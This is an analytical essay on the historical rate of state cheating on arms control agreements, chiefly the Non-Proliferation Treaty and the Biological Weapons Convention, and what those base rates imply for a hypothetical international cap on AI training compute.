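# How often states have cheated on arms control and technology agreements, and what that implies for an AI agreement

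## What counts as breaking an agreement, and how a rate is calculated

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit, destroy or do without certain weapons. The best known are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all but five members promise not to have nuclear weapons; the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972; the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993; and several twentieth-century agreements between Washington and Moscow on missiles and missile defences. Export controls, by which governments keep sensitive technology from certain buyers, serve a similar purpose. An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence would belong to this group.

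An AI agreement reduces risk only to the extent that its parties comply. A party is a state that has legally bound itself to a treaty; signing alone does not make a state a party. If five governments refrain from building a dangerous system and a sixth builds it in secret, the five have given up the system's benefits and still face the danger. Assessing an AI agreement therefore requires some estimate of how often parties cheat, and the natural place to start is how often they have cheated before. The record is mixed. GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), the work of an international expert group, credits the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe with eliminating more than 80,000 military items. It also notes that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme stayed largely unknown until the 1991 Gulf War, even though Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation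 Treaty and under full safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting and inspection of nuclear material.

Suppose that the United States, China and a few other states agree to cap the computing power that anyone on their territory may use in a single training run, the process that produces an AI model. Each government declares its large data centres and accepts monitoring of them. Any party may leave after giving notice. Real proposals differ in their details, but this example has a limit, a way of checking it and an exit, which are the parts that matter for counting violations.

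### Four kinds of conduct

People use "cheating" for acts with very different consequences. A technical violation breaks a rule without defeating the treaty's purpose. Under the compute cap, for example, a government might file its list of data centres three months late. In a real case, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) lists Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia as NPT parties that by 2024 had still not brought into force the safeguards agreement the treaty requires. None of them is among the countries whose nuclear conduct the department then examines.

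Defection is a deliberate violation that defeats the agreement's purpose, such as a secret training run far above the agreed cap. The Soviet Union defected from the Biological Weapons Convention by running a biological weapons programme for years while it was a party to the treaty, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Withdrawal means leaving openly and lawfully under the treaty's exit clause. A party to the compute cap gives notice, waits out the notice period and can then train models above the cap. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, in 2002.

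Non-participation means never joining an agreement, as when a state with plenty of AI chips declines to sign. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 without breaking the NPT, because neither had ever joined it.

Some cases are hard to classify. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but by the U.S. State Department's account it was already violating the treaty's central articles. Counting that case as a withdrawal makes the NPT's record look better than it was. New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* treats as over by February 2026, raises a different problem. Russia stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required. The U.S. State Department (2025), in its separate report on that treaty, called the notifications a principal means of learning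 what Russia was doing with its weapons. The United States then withheld its own data, as what it regards as a lawful countermeasure. Both countries acted openly, and neither withdrew from the treaty by doing so. Whether their conduct amounts to defection depends on how far one thinks a limit still holds without the means to check it.

Whether an act is a breach can also depend on intent. Laboratory work on anthrax is legal if the aim is a vaccine and illegal if the aim is a weapon, as GCSP points out, and the two can look alike from outside. In other cases the treaty text is ambiguous. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground had equally authentic English and Russian versions, but the English "debris" did not mean quite the same as the Russian "osadki", so the two sides argued over whether Soviet underground explosions that let only radioactive gas drift across the border were breaches.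 A compute cap could lead to a similar dispute. If a company trained two halves of a model in separate data centres, each under the limit, and then joined them, the parties might disagree over whether that was one training run.

International law has a category close to defection, the "material" breach. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object and purpose, and it entitles other parties to suspend the treaty towards the offender. Specialists disagree about how to use the word "violation". The GCSP group avoided it for fear that readers would take it to mean only material breaches, while the State Department applies it to any act or omission contrary to a state's legal obligations. Two counts of "violations" may therefore cover different things. The broad sense is more useful for counting, provided that "defection"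 is reserved for the serious cases.

### Who pronounces on compliance

Councils of governments, or single governments, usually decide whether a state has broken an arms control agreement. The GCSP group could find no arms control treaty that lets a party bring an accused state before an independent tribunal and oblige it to accept the judgment. Two treaties mention the International Court of Justice, but only for advisory opinions.

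Member states voting on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judge whether a country has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance with its agreement (IAEA, 2026), by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The agency's statute calls for the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the Board did not vote to do so until 9 September 2026, fifteen months later and after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. That vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and because both hold vetoes in the Security Council, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) rates action there as unlikely.

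A finding of this kind concerns the safeguards agreement, which is separate from the NPT. The NPT itself uses neither "compliance" nor "non-compliance", and according to GCSP, as of 2007 no state that had failed its safeguards obligations had received a formal finding against it under the NPT. The Board also has some discretion over when to call a breach "non-compliance". *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the Board never applied the term to breaches by Egypt and South Korea. Counting Board findings therefore gives a smaller number than counting known breaches.

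The member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 over repeated use of chemical weapons. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) describes this as the first such suspension since the organisation began work in 1997. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the news site SpaceWar. The organisation's executive council restored the rights by consensus in July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, according to the German broadcaster DW. Biological weapons have no comparable organisation, and parties must take up their suspicions with one another or with the Security Council. When Cuba accused the United States in 1997 of dropping crop pests from an aircraft, the parties reached no definitive conclusion.

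The U.S. State Department must by law report every year on how well other countries and the United States keep their agreements. Its report is unusually useful for counting violations because it separates a "violation", which the government has determined took place, from a "compliance concern", where the government has reason for suspicion but the facts or the law are uncertain. The 2025 edition says the evidence does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the NPT in 2024, but it still expresses concern about Burma's openness about past nuclear work. The same edition finds the United States in compliance with all its agreements. The U.S. government has its own interests as a party to agreements it judges, which is one reason to treat any count of cheating with care.

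The United States and China would face the same choice under the compute cap. They could judge each other's compliance, or they could leave that judgment to a council in which both vote.

### Base rates, reference classes and priors

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Before reading a new customer's loan application, for example, a bank can look at how many past borrowers failed to repay. If 3 in 100 did, the base rate is 3%. The bank could use all its past borrowers as the reference class or, if the customer wants to open a restaurant, only those who ran restaurants, who may have failed to repay far more often. Neither class is the single correct one, because the restaurant owners resemble the applicant more closely, but there are fewer of them, so chance has more influence on their rate.

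The prior is the probability the bank assigns before it looks at this customer's accounts. The bank usually sets it at or near the base rate, then adjusts the estimate as it learns more. For the compute cap, the past borrowers are parties to earlier agreements. The prior is the chance of defection that a careful person would assign before considering details such as how good the monitoring is or what the parties stand to gain. Most of the argument is about which reference class to use. The members of the NPT, the great powers that signed arms limits with their rivals, and the governments that promised to restrict exports are each a plausible comparison.

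Even with the class settled, the same history can yield very different numbers. Revill and colleagues say that outright violations of treaties on weapons of mass destruction are rare. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, say that agreements which nobody ever violated are "rare indeed". Both claims can be true, because the first is mainly about how states behave and the second is about whether anyone ever violated a given agreement.

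### One record, four rates

For example, a hypothetical treaty bans a weapon and has 100 parties, 20 of which have the laboratories and engineers to build it. Over 25 years, 4 of those 20 break the treaty, each once. The table uses the party-year, which is one party bound by the treaty for one year.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per party | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% | How likely was a member picked at random to defect during the 25 years? |
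| Per capable party | 4 ÷ 20 | 20% | How likely was a member that could build the weapon to defect during the 25 years? |
| Per party-year | 4 ÷ (100 × 25) | 0.16% | How likely was a member to begin defecting in any one year? |
| Per treaty | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% | Did anyone defect? |

The 4% rate is low largely because 80 of the members could not have built the weapon if they had tried. They did comply, but that is little evidence of how states behave when they are able to cheat. The 20% rate is a better guide for the compute cap, whose members would join precisely because they can train powerful models. But that rate depends on which states are judged capable. If 40 states were counted, with the same 4 defectors, it would drop to 10%.

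The party-year rate is for comparing treaties of different sizes and ages. A second treaty with 10 parties and one defection in 5 years would have a per-party rate of 10%, two and a half times the large treaty's 4%. Its party-year rate would be 2%, more than twelve times the large treaty's 0.16%. The gap is larger per party-year because the second treaty's record covers only 5 years, compared with 25 for the large treaty.

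A yearly rate can also be used to estimate the risk over other periods. Among the 20 capable parties alone, 4 defections in 500 party-years come to 0.8% a year. At that rate, a single capable party has about an 8% chance of defecting within ten years. For six such parties over the same period, the chance that at least one defects is 1 − 0.992⁶⁰, or about 38%. This calculation assumes that each party decides independently and faces the same risk every year. Both assumptions are simplifications, since a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a new reason to cheat.

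The same calculation explains the 100% figure. Even if the risk is only 0.16% per party-year, the chance of at least one defection over 2,500 party-years is about 98%. Nearly all large, long-lived treaties will therefore have had at least one cheat, even if almost every member complies. The 100% figure matters a great deal if a single secret project is enough to cause the harm, but not much if the harm grows with the number of cheats.

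All of these rates measure how often defections begin. If each of the 4 defectors kept its programme going for ten years, parties were in breach for 40 of the 2,500 party-years. The chance that a given member was cheating at a given moment would then be 1.6%, ten times the chance that it started cheating in a given year.

So far only the denominator has varied, but the choice of numerator matters just as much. If 30 other parties filed their declarations late, a tally of all violations would reach 34% of members, though the weapon would be no more widespread than before. Open departures have the opposite effect, because they leave more states free to build the weapon without raising the violation rate. Suppose 2 more of the 20 capable parties withdraw lawfully and 5 other capable states never join. The defection rate among capable parties is still 20%, but 11 of the 25 states that could build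 the weapon, or 44%, spent some or all of the period free of the ban or in breach of it. Similarly, a chip-rich country that refused to sign the compute cap would never appear in a count of violations, but it could still train the system that the cap exists to prevent.

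## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: few cheats among many members

The NPT is a good first case because it has been in force since 1970 and almost every state belongs to it. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Five members may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. The other members accept inspections and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology.

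They also get some assurance that their neighbours are not building a bomb. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked states on what conditions they would renounce nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow recounts in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that most of the 62 that replied would do so only if their neighbours did too. The treaty's value to each member therefore depends on what the others do, and the same would be true of the compute cap.

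### What inspectors can see

Every member without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The government declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors audit the declaration. If a reactor operator reports unloading 100 fuel assemblies into a storage pond, for example, inspectors count them, attach seals and leave cameras running. On the next visit, they can tell whether anyone has removed fuel, which contains plutonium that could be extracted for a weapon.

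Until 1997 this system had a large gap. Inspectors could check whether a declaration was correct, but they had little means of checking whether it was complete. A government could follow the rules at its declared reactor and build a secret plant elsewhere. Iraq did some of its secret weapons work right next to buildings that inspectors visited. The IAEA could request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) describes such inspections as exceedingly rare, because they are politically sensitive and the procedure is unclear.

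After the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A state that accepts it must declare nuclear facilities even if they hold no nuclear material, and inspectors may follow up suspicious signs at undeclared locations. The protocol also widened the use of environmental sampling. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium leaves microscopic particles on nearby surfaces, and a laboratory can tell from a swab which kind of activity took place. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, described the change as a move from accounting to "detective work". The NPT does not oblige states to accept the protocol, so a government that is hiding nuclear activities can refuse it.

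### Nine members that sought a bomb

Kaplow treats an NPT member as violating the treaty if and only if it is seeking nuclear weapons. Late paperwork and unreported facilities do not count, so his violations are nearly the same as defections. His definition also does not rely on votes by the IAEA's Board, which has never defined non-compliance, according to *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*.

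Kaplow finds that 16 states, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers, had an active nuclear weapons programme at some time between 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, and 2010. Nine of them were treaty members during at least part of their programme. No more than six members were seeking weapons at the same time, and only North Korea went on to build a bomb.

The nine appear to be Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Kaplow does not list them together, so this list is drawn from his chart of programmes and his text. The other seven, including India, Pakistan and South Africa, ran their programmes outside the treaty. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its small arsenal.

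Any such list involves judgement. Kaplow started from a dataset that Jo and Gartzke published in 2007 and added Libya and Syria. He accepts that reasonable analysts disagree about when particular programmes were active. He got similar statistical results with an alternative list by Singh and Way, although that tests his model more than the count of nine. Some governments may have wanted only the option of building a bomb, and Kaplow describes several of the 1970s programmes as efforts to develop a "latent" capability. A stricter count, limited to the cases that became international crises (Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran), would give five defectors instead of nine.

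The treaty had about 187 members by the end of Kaplow's period, or 182 without the five nuclear powers. His data cover 5,662 party-years.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Members that sought a weapon | 9 ÷ 182 | 4.9% |
| The same, strict list | 5 ÷ 182 | 2.7% |
| Defections per party-year | 9 ÷ 5,662 | 0.16% |
| Members that obtained a weapon | 1 ÷ 182 | 0.5% |

Kaplow's chart shows Iran with two programmes, one that ended in the 1970s and another that began in the 1980s. Counting both would raise the yearly rate slightly, to 0.18%. Extending the period to the present would lower the rate to about 0.1% if no further member has started a programme since 2010, because it would add another 16 years of compliance by some 182 states.

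Most of those 182 states could not have built a bomb. No agreed list exists of the ones that could, but a rough substitute is the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which lists 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Excluding the five nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan leaves 36. Four of these (Iran, North Korea, Romania and South Korea) are among Kaplow's nine violators, or 11%. The other five violators are not on the list, though they plainly had some nuclear capacity. Adding them gives 9 out of 41, or 22%. That figure is probably too high, since those five were added because they cheated.

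So roughly one in ten to one in five capable members defected. Kaplow's party-years average about 31 years of membership per state. If the capable states were members for that long on average, they defected at a rate of roughly 0.4% to 0.7% a year. A state with a research reactor may still be far from able to build a bomb, so fewer states may have been truly capable, and the rate among them would then be higher.

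Minor violations were far more common. A new member has 18 months to bring its safeguards agreement into force, but according to Kaplow, only 55% of members had one in force in 1995, a share that rose to 87% by 2010. Some of those without one in 1995 were not in violation, because 51 countries joined during the 1990s and the newest members still had time left. Saudi Arabia, however, took 20 years, and the agreement that took effect in 2008 was a reduced version for states with very little nuclear material, which limits what inspectors can visit. For decades the IAEA could not check whether a state using this version was entitled to it, a loophole it began to close in 2005. Kaplow knows of no state that used the loophole to hide a weapons programme. Counting every missing agreement as a violation would put up to 45% of members in breach in 1995, about nine times the share that ever sought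 a weapon.

### Who found the programmes, and how late

The five best-known cases came to light in quite different ways. In the table, the lag runs from the start of the programme or the year the state joined the NPT, whichever came later.

| State | In breach from | Exposed | Lag | Who exposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1980 | 1991 | 11 years | Inspectors, after a war | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
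| North Korea | 1985 | 1992 | 7 years | U.S. intelligence and inspectors | Left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | 1975 | 2003 | 28 years | Its own government, under pressure | Gave up the programme |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Israel, by an air strike | Lost its reactor |
| Iran | 1980s | 2002 | Over 12 years | Iranian opposition groups | Unresolved |

Iraq's start date of 1980 comes from Peh and Park. Kaplow's chart puts the start in the 1970s, which would make the lag longer. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only because Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors on the victors' terms. Iraq was also the subject of the best-known false alarm, when the U.S. government wrongly believed before the 2003 invasion that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

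Libya pursued nuclear weapons from 1970 and joined the NPT in 1975. Its government disclosed the programme in 2003 and let inspectors verify that it was gone. By then the government was in secret talks with Washington and London, which had intercepted centrifuge parts that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's supply network was sending to Libya. Kaplow notes that some analysts think Libya's leaders feared an attack like the one on Iraq that year.

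Syria began building a reactor in secret in 2001, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in 2007. Peh and Park list Syria among the cases that the IAEA detected by its own means, because samples from the site contained man-made uranium particles. But inspectors took those samples in 2008, after the air strike had drawn attention to the site, so they seem to have confirmed what Israel had already found. Egypt is a better example of unaided detection. Samples taken there in 2007 and 2008 contained particles of highly enriched uranium, though Kaplow does not count Egypt among the states that sought a weapon.

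Iranian opposition groups revealed two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, in August 2002, and inspections confirmed their reports. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. In 2006 it referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed its first sanctions on Iran that year. Peh and Park blame Iranian obstruction and international politics for the four-year delay.

The median lag among the five is Iraq's 11 years. North Korea is the only case in which inspectors produced the decisive evidence before a war, an air strike, an opposition group or the government itself revealed the programme. Three of the five began their programmes when inspectors had only the older, weaker powers, as did Iran. Only Syria's began after 1997, and the Additional Protocol was of little help there because no state has to accept it.

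### North Korea as a success for detection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying four power reactors. It did not sign its safeguards agreement until 1992. By then American intelligence had noticed suspicious buildings at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex.

IAEA inspectors visited North Korea six times between May 1992 and February 1993. North Korea told them it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors collected residue from the sealed cabinets where technicians had handled the material. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium indicates how long ago the plutonium was extracted. The residue pointed to three separate rounds of extraction between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated the true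 amount at 7 to 14 kilograms, and the agency's rule of thumb is that a bomb takes 8 kilograms.

The IAEA then asked to see two waste sites, which could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had. American satellites had photographed such sites under camouflage. North Korea refused, and refused again when the agency formally requested a special inspection. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, in exchange for talks with the United States.

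In 1994, after considering bombing Yongbyon, the United States concluded the Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for energy aid, relief from sanctions and a security guarantee. Inspectors monitored the freeze until 2002, but the deal confined them to the frozen sites, so they missed a separate uranium enrichment programme, which came to light that year. The Framework collapsed, and North Korea left the NPT in January 2003.

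Peh and Park argue that this history, which most people regard as the NPT's worst failure, was in an important respect a success. The treaty and the IAEA can reveal that a state is building a bomb, but they have no power to stop it. The Security Council and the major powers must then decide how to respond. Judging the treaty by the absence of cheats is an odd way to measure an inspection system, because the treaty looks worse every time inspectors catch one. In North Korea, inspectors caught a false declaration within a year of their first visit. The Security Council's resolution of May 1993 rested on their findings rather than on American intelligence, and the freeze that eventually followed delayed the plutonium programme for years.

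This is a fair standard for judging inspectors, but it is much less useful for estimating how much danger a treaty removes, because a state that cheats, gets caught and builds the bomb anyway counts as a success. Peh and Park also end their analysis in 2003, three years before North Korea's first nuclear test, on the grounds that the country's status after it left the treaty is a political question. Even before 2003 the record is mixed. Inspectors exposed the plutonium programme seven years after North Korea joined, with help from American satellites, and they did not find the uranium programme. Peh and Park attribute this last failure to the Agreed Framework's limits on inspections.

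The effect of exposing a violation depended on what other governments were willing to do in response. The 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's programme, an air strike ended Syria's, and Libya gave up its own in 2003, shortly after the United States had invaded Iraq over suspected weapons. In North Korea's case, the UN Security Council, faced with a possible Chinese veto, could not agree on a response, and the United States decided that the likely consequences of an attack were too severe.

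### Iran since the bombing

Iran shows what can happen to inspections when other states do use force. On 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA Director General's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at the time. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the stock would be enough for ten bombs by an IAEA yardstick if enriched further.

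The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors no longer know where it is. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement terminated in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

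The June report records an inspection at only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power station. The Board responded on 10 June by passing a resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The resolution states that the IAEA cannot verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, which is not a finding that Iran has done so.

Matters had not improved by late November. Inspectors have never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says it remains committed to safeguards but cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites (Associated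 Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Iran is still a party to the NPT and is already one of Kaplow's nine, so none of this changes the count. The count doesn't show whether Iran is seeking a weapon now. U.S. intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, whereas Kaplow's data show the programme continuing to 2010. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but inspectors lost most of what they knew about its stock as a result. If Iran decided to build a bomb, other states would now get less warning from inspectors than they would have in early 2025.

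The NPT's members meet every five years to review how the treaty is working, and the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. Its president withdrew the final draft because the parties could not agree on how to address Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war against Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail. A single dispute can block a text that needs everyone's consent, so these failures do not show that more members are cheating.

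### Whether cheating spreads

If governments comply partly because others do, news of cheating should make more of them cheat. Kaplow tested this. He recorded whether each NPT member, apart from the five nuclear powers, was seeking a nuclear weapon in each year from 1968 to 2010. He measured the treaty's recent track record as the change in the number of violators over the previous three years, so a rise from three to five counts as +2. He then used a statistical model to estimate how a state's chance of having a weapons programme varies with this change. Fuller versions of the model account for other influences, such as the state's wealth, recent wars, alliances and whether a rival has a nuclear programme.

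His coefficients imply that each additional violator in the three-year trend roughly doubles the odds that a member is seeking a weapon. This hardly matters for most members, because their probability of seeking one is tiny to begin with. But for states that resemble past violators, the probability rises by about 25 percentage points when the trend moves from slightly good to slightly bad. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on very few cheats. Between the best and the worst trend in the data, the probability rises by about 70 points more for high-risk states than for low-risk ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 95 points.

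Kaplow (2022) uses Japan as an example in *Compliance*, a chapter of his later book on the treaty. Japanese officials once warned Washington that more nuclear tests by India or others could push Japan towards a bomb of its own. In the mid-1990s, when the treaty was doing well, a Japanese defence study concluded that Japan should not acquire nuclear weapons, partly because a breakdown of the non-proliferation system would be harmful.

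A state that starts a weapons programme adds one to the number of violators, so the trend worsens that year even if no state is reacting to another. In one of his checks, Kaplow avoided this problem by counting only violations outside a state's own region, which excludes both the state itself and the neighbours it might fear, and the association held.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because governments cannot respond to cheating they do not know about. Kaplow reran the analysis on the assumption that some states learn of a programme only after five years, and again the result held. But all five programmes in the table above stayed hidden for longer than that, although intelligence services may have passed on their suspicions sooner. Part of the pattern may also have a different cause, such as India's nuclear test in 1974 or the end of the Cold War, which affected many governments at once.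 Kaplow's best evidence against that explanation is a comparison with states outside the NPT. When the trend was bad, members were over 25 percentage points more likely than non-members to seek a weapon, and when it was good they were about 10 points less likely. A shock that affected everyone equally would not produce that difference.

The track record had no significant effect in periods when few members were under full inspection. It began to matter once about a quarter were, presumably because a clean record is weak evidence of compliance if nobody can detect cheating.

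With this kind of contagion, the chance that at least one of the compute cap's six parties defects within ten years is still about 38% at a yearly risk of 0.8% each, since there is nothing to copy until the first defection. But if news of that defection doubled the yearly risk for the remaining five, the chance of a second defection within the next three years would rise from 11% to about 21%.

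## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, though it had 186 parties at the end of 2024 by the U.S. State Department's count, almost as many as the NPT. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The 1972 convention, in force since March 1975, also bans possession. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, and they may not have weapons for spreading them. A party that already has any of these must destroy them or turn them to peaceful use.

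The treaty sets no maximum quantities and lists no forbidden germs, so whether a laboratory is legal depends largely on its purpose.

### How the treaty came to have no inspectors

Britain proposed the treaty, and its draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States had less reason to insist on inspections because it had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use.

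In 1987 the parties agreed to exchange information every year about relevant research and facilities. Submitting these declarations is a political commitment with no legal force, and no international body checks them. The number of parties submitting one rose steadily for several years, reaching more than 110, or about 60% of all parties, in 2024.

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. States would have declared their most relevant facilities, received visits from inspectors and accepted investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because weapons work can look like medical research, and that they would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters thought that even imperfect inspections would make cheating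 riskier. The talks collapsed, and that December the parties suspended their review conference after the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The compute cap could face the same objection about secrecy, since its inspectors would enter data centres that hold trade secrets.

The parties are still discussing verification, one of seven subjects on which a working group is due to report to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had five days of negotiation left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

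### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and its leaders decided to expand the programme before they signed the convention. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Zilinskas, who co-wrote a history of the programme with him, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 (Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*).

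Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but answered to the military. The cover was partly true, since about half the staff worked on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The government classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons, which were legal.

Estimates of the Soviet programme's size vary widely. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Federation of American Scientists gives 20 to 30 laboratories and 25,000 to 32,000 employees. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, puts the total at 65,000, including support staff and a wide range of civilian institutes. Even on the lowest estimate, tens of thousands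 of people worked in a programme whose scale stayed hidden from other governments for over a decade.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological facility called Compound 19. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Declassified files in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show how long it took outsiders to establish the true cause.

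In October 1979, an émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident. The CIA first assessed the report that same month and found too little evidence to blame an illegal weapon. Analysts then went back to satellite images from the spring and saw what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. By about 1980, the CIA considered an accidental release from a weapons facility the most logical explanation.

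The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical because much of it was second-hand and some of the expected medical signs were missing. He had also helped investigate another American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States and called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible", a view he repeated to the Senate in 1989.

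Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him visit in 1992 and 1993. His team mapped where the victims had been, compared the map with wind records, and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. He still thought the release was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the convention allows, while American analysts thought it was far larger. So a leading independent scientist who had seen the intelligence reports was wrong about the central question for about a decade, and he settled it only once he could investigate on site.

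### Defectors, denials and the admission of 1992

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 (Zilinskas dates the defection to March) and described the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later told American officials more. Their accounts showed that the Reagan administration's accusations through the 1980s, which many scientists had doubted, had if anything understated the programme.

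*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal papers that record how Soviet officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed offering the United States some information about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict all earlier claims that the country had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. In May the American and British ambassadors formally protested. The Politburo member responsible for the arms industry then sent a letter that gave even Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme.

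By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and diplomats privately pressed the Soviet leadership about its biological weapons program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. A government that discovers a violation often wants other things from the violator. President Bush had not raised the program at all when he met Gorbachev in December 1989, at a time when the future of Germany was also on the agenda.

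In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told Bush that the accusations were true, and he said so publicly in May. Yeltsin promised to close the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to the United States and Britain. Talks on access ended in 1996 with the laboratories still closed. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, the Russian government has again said that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

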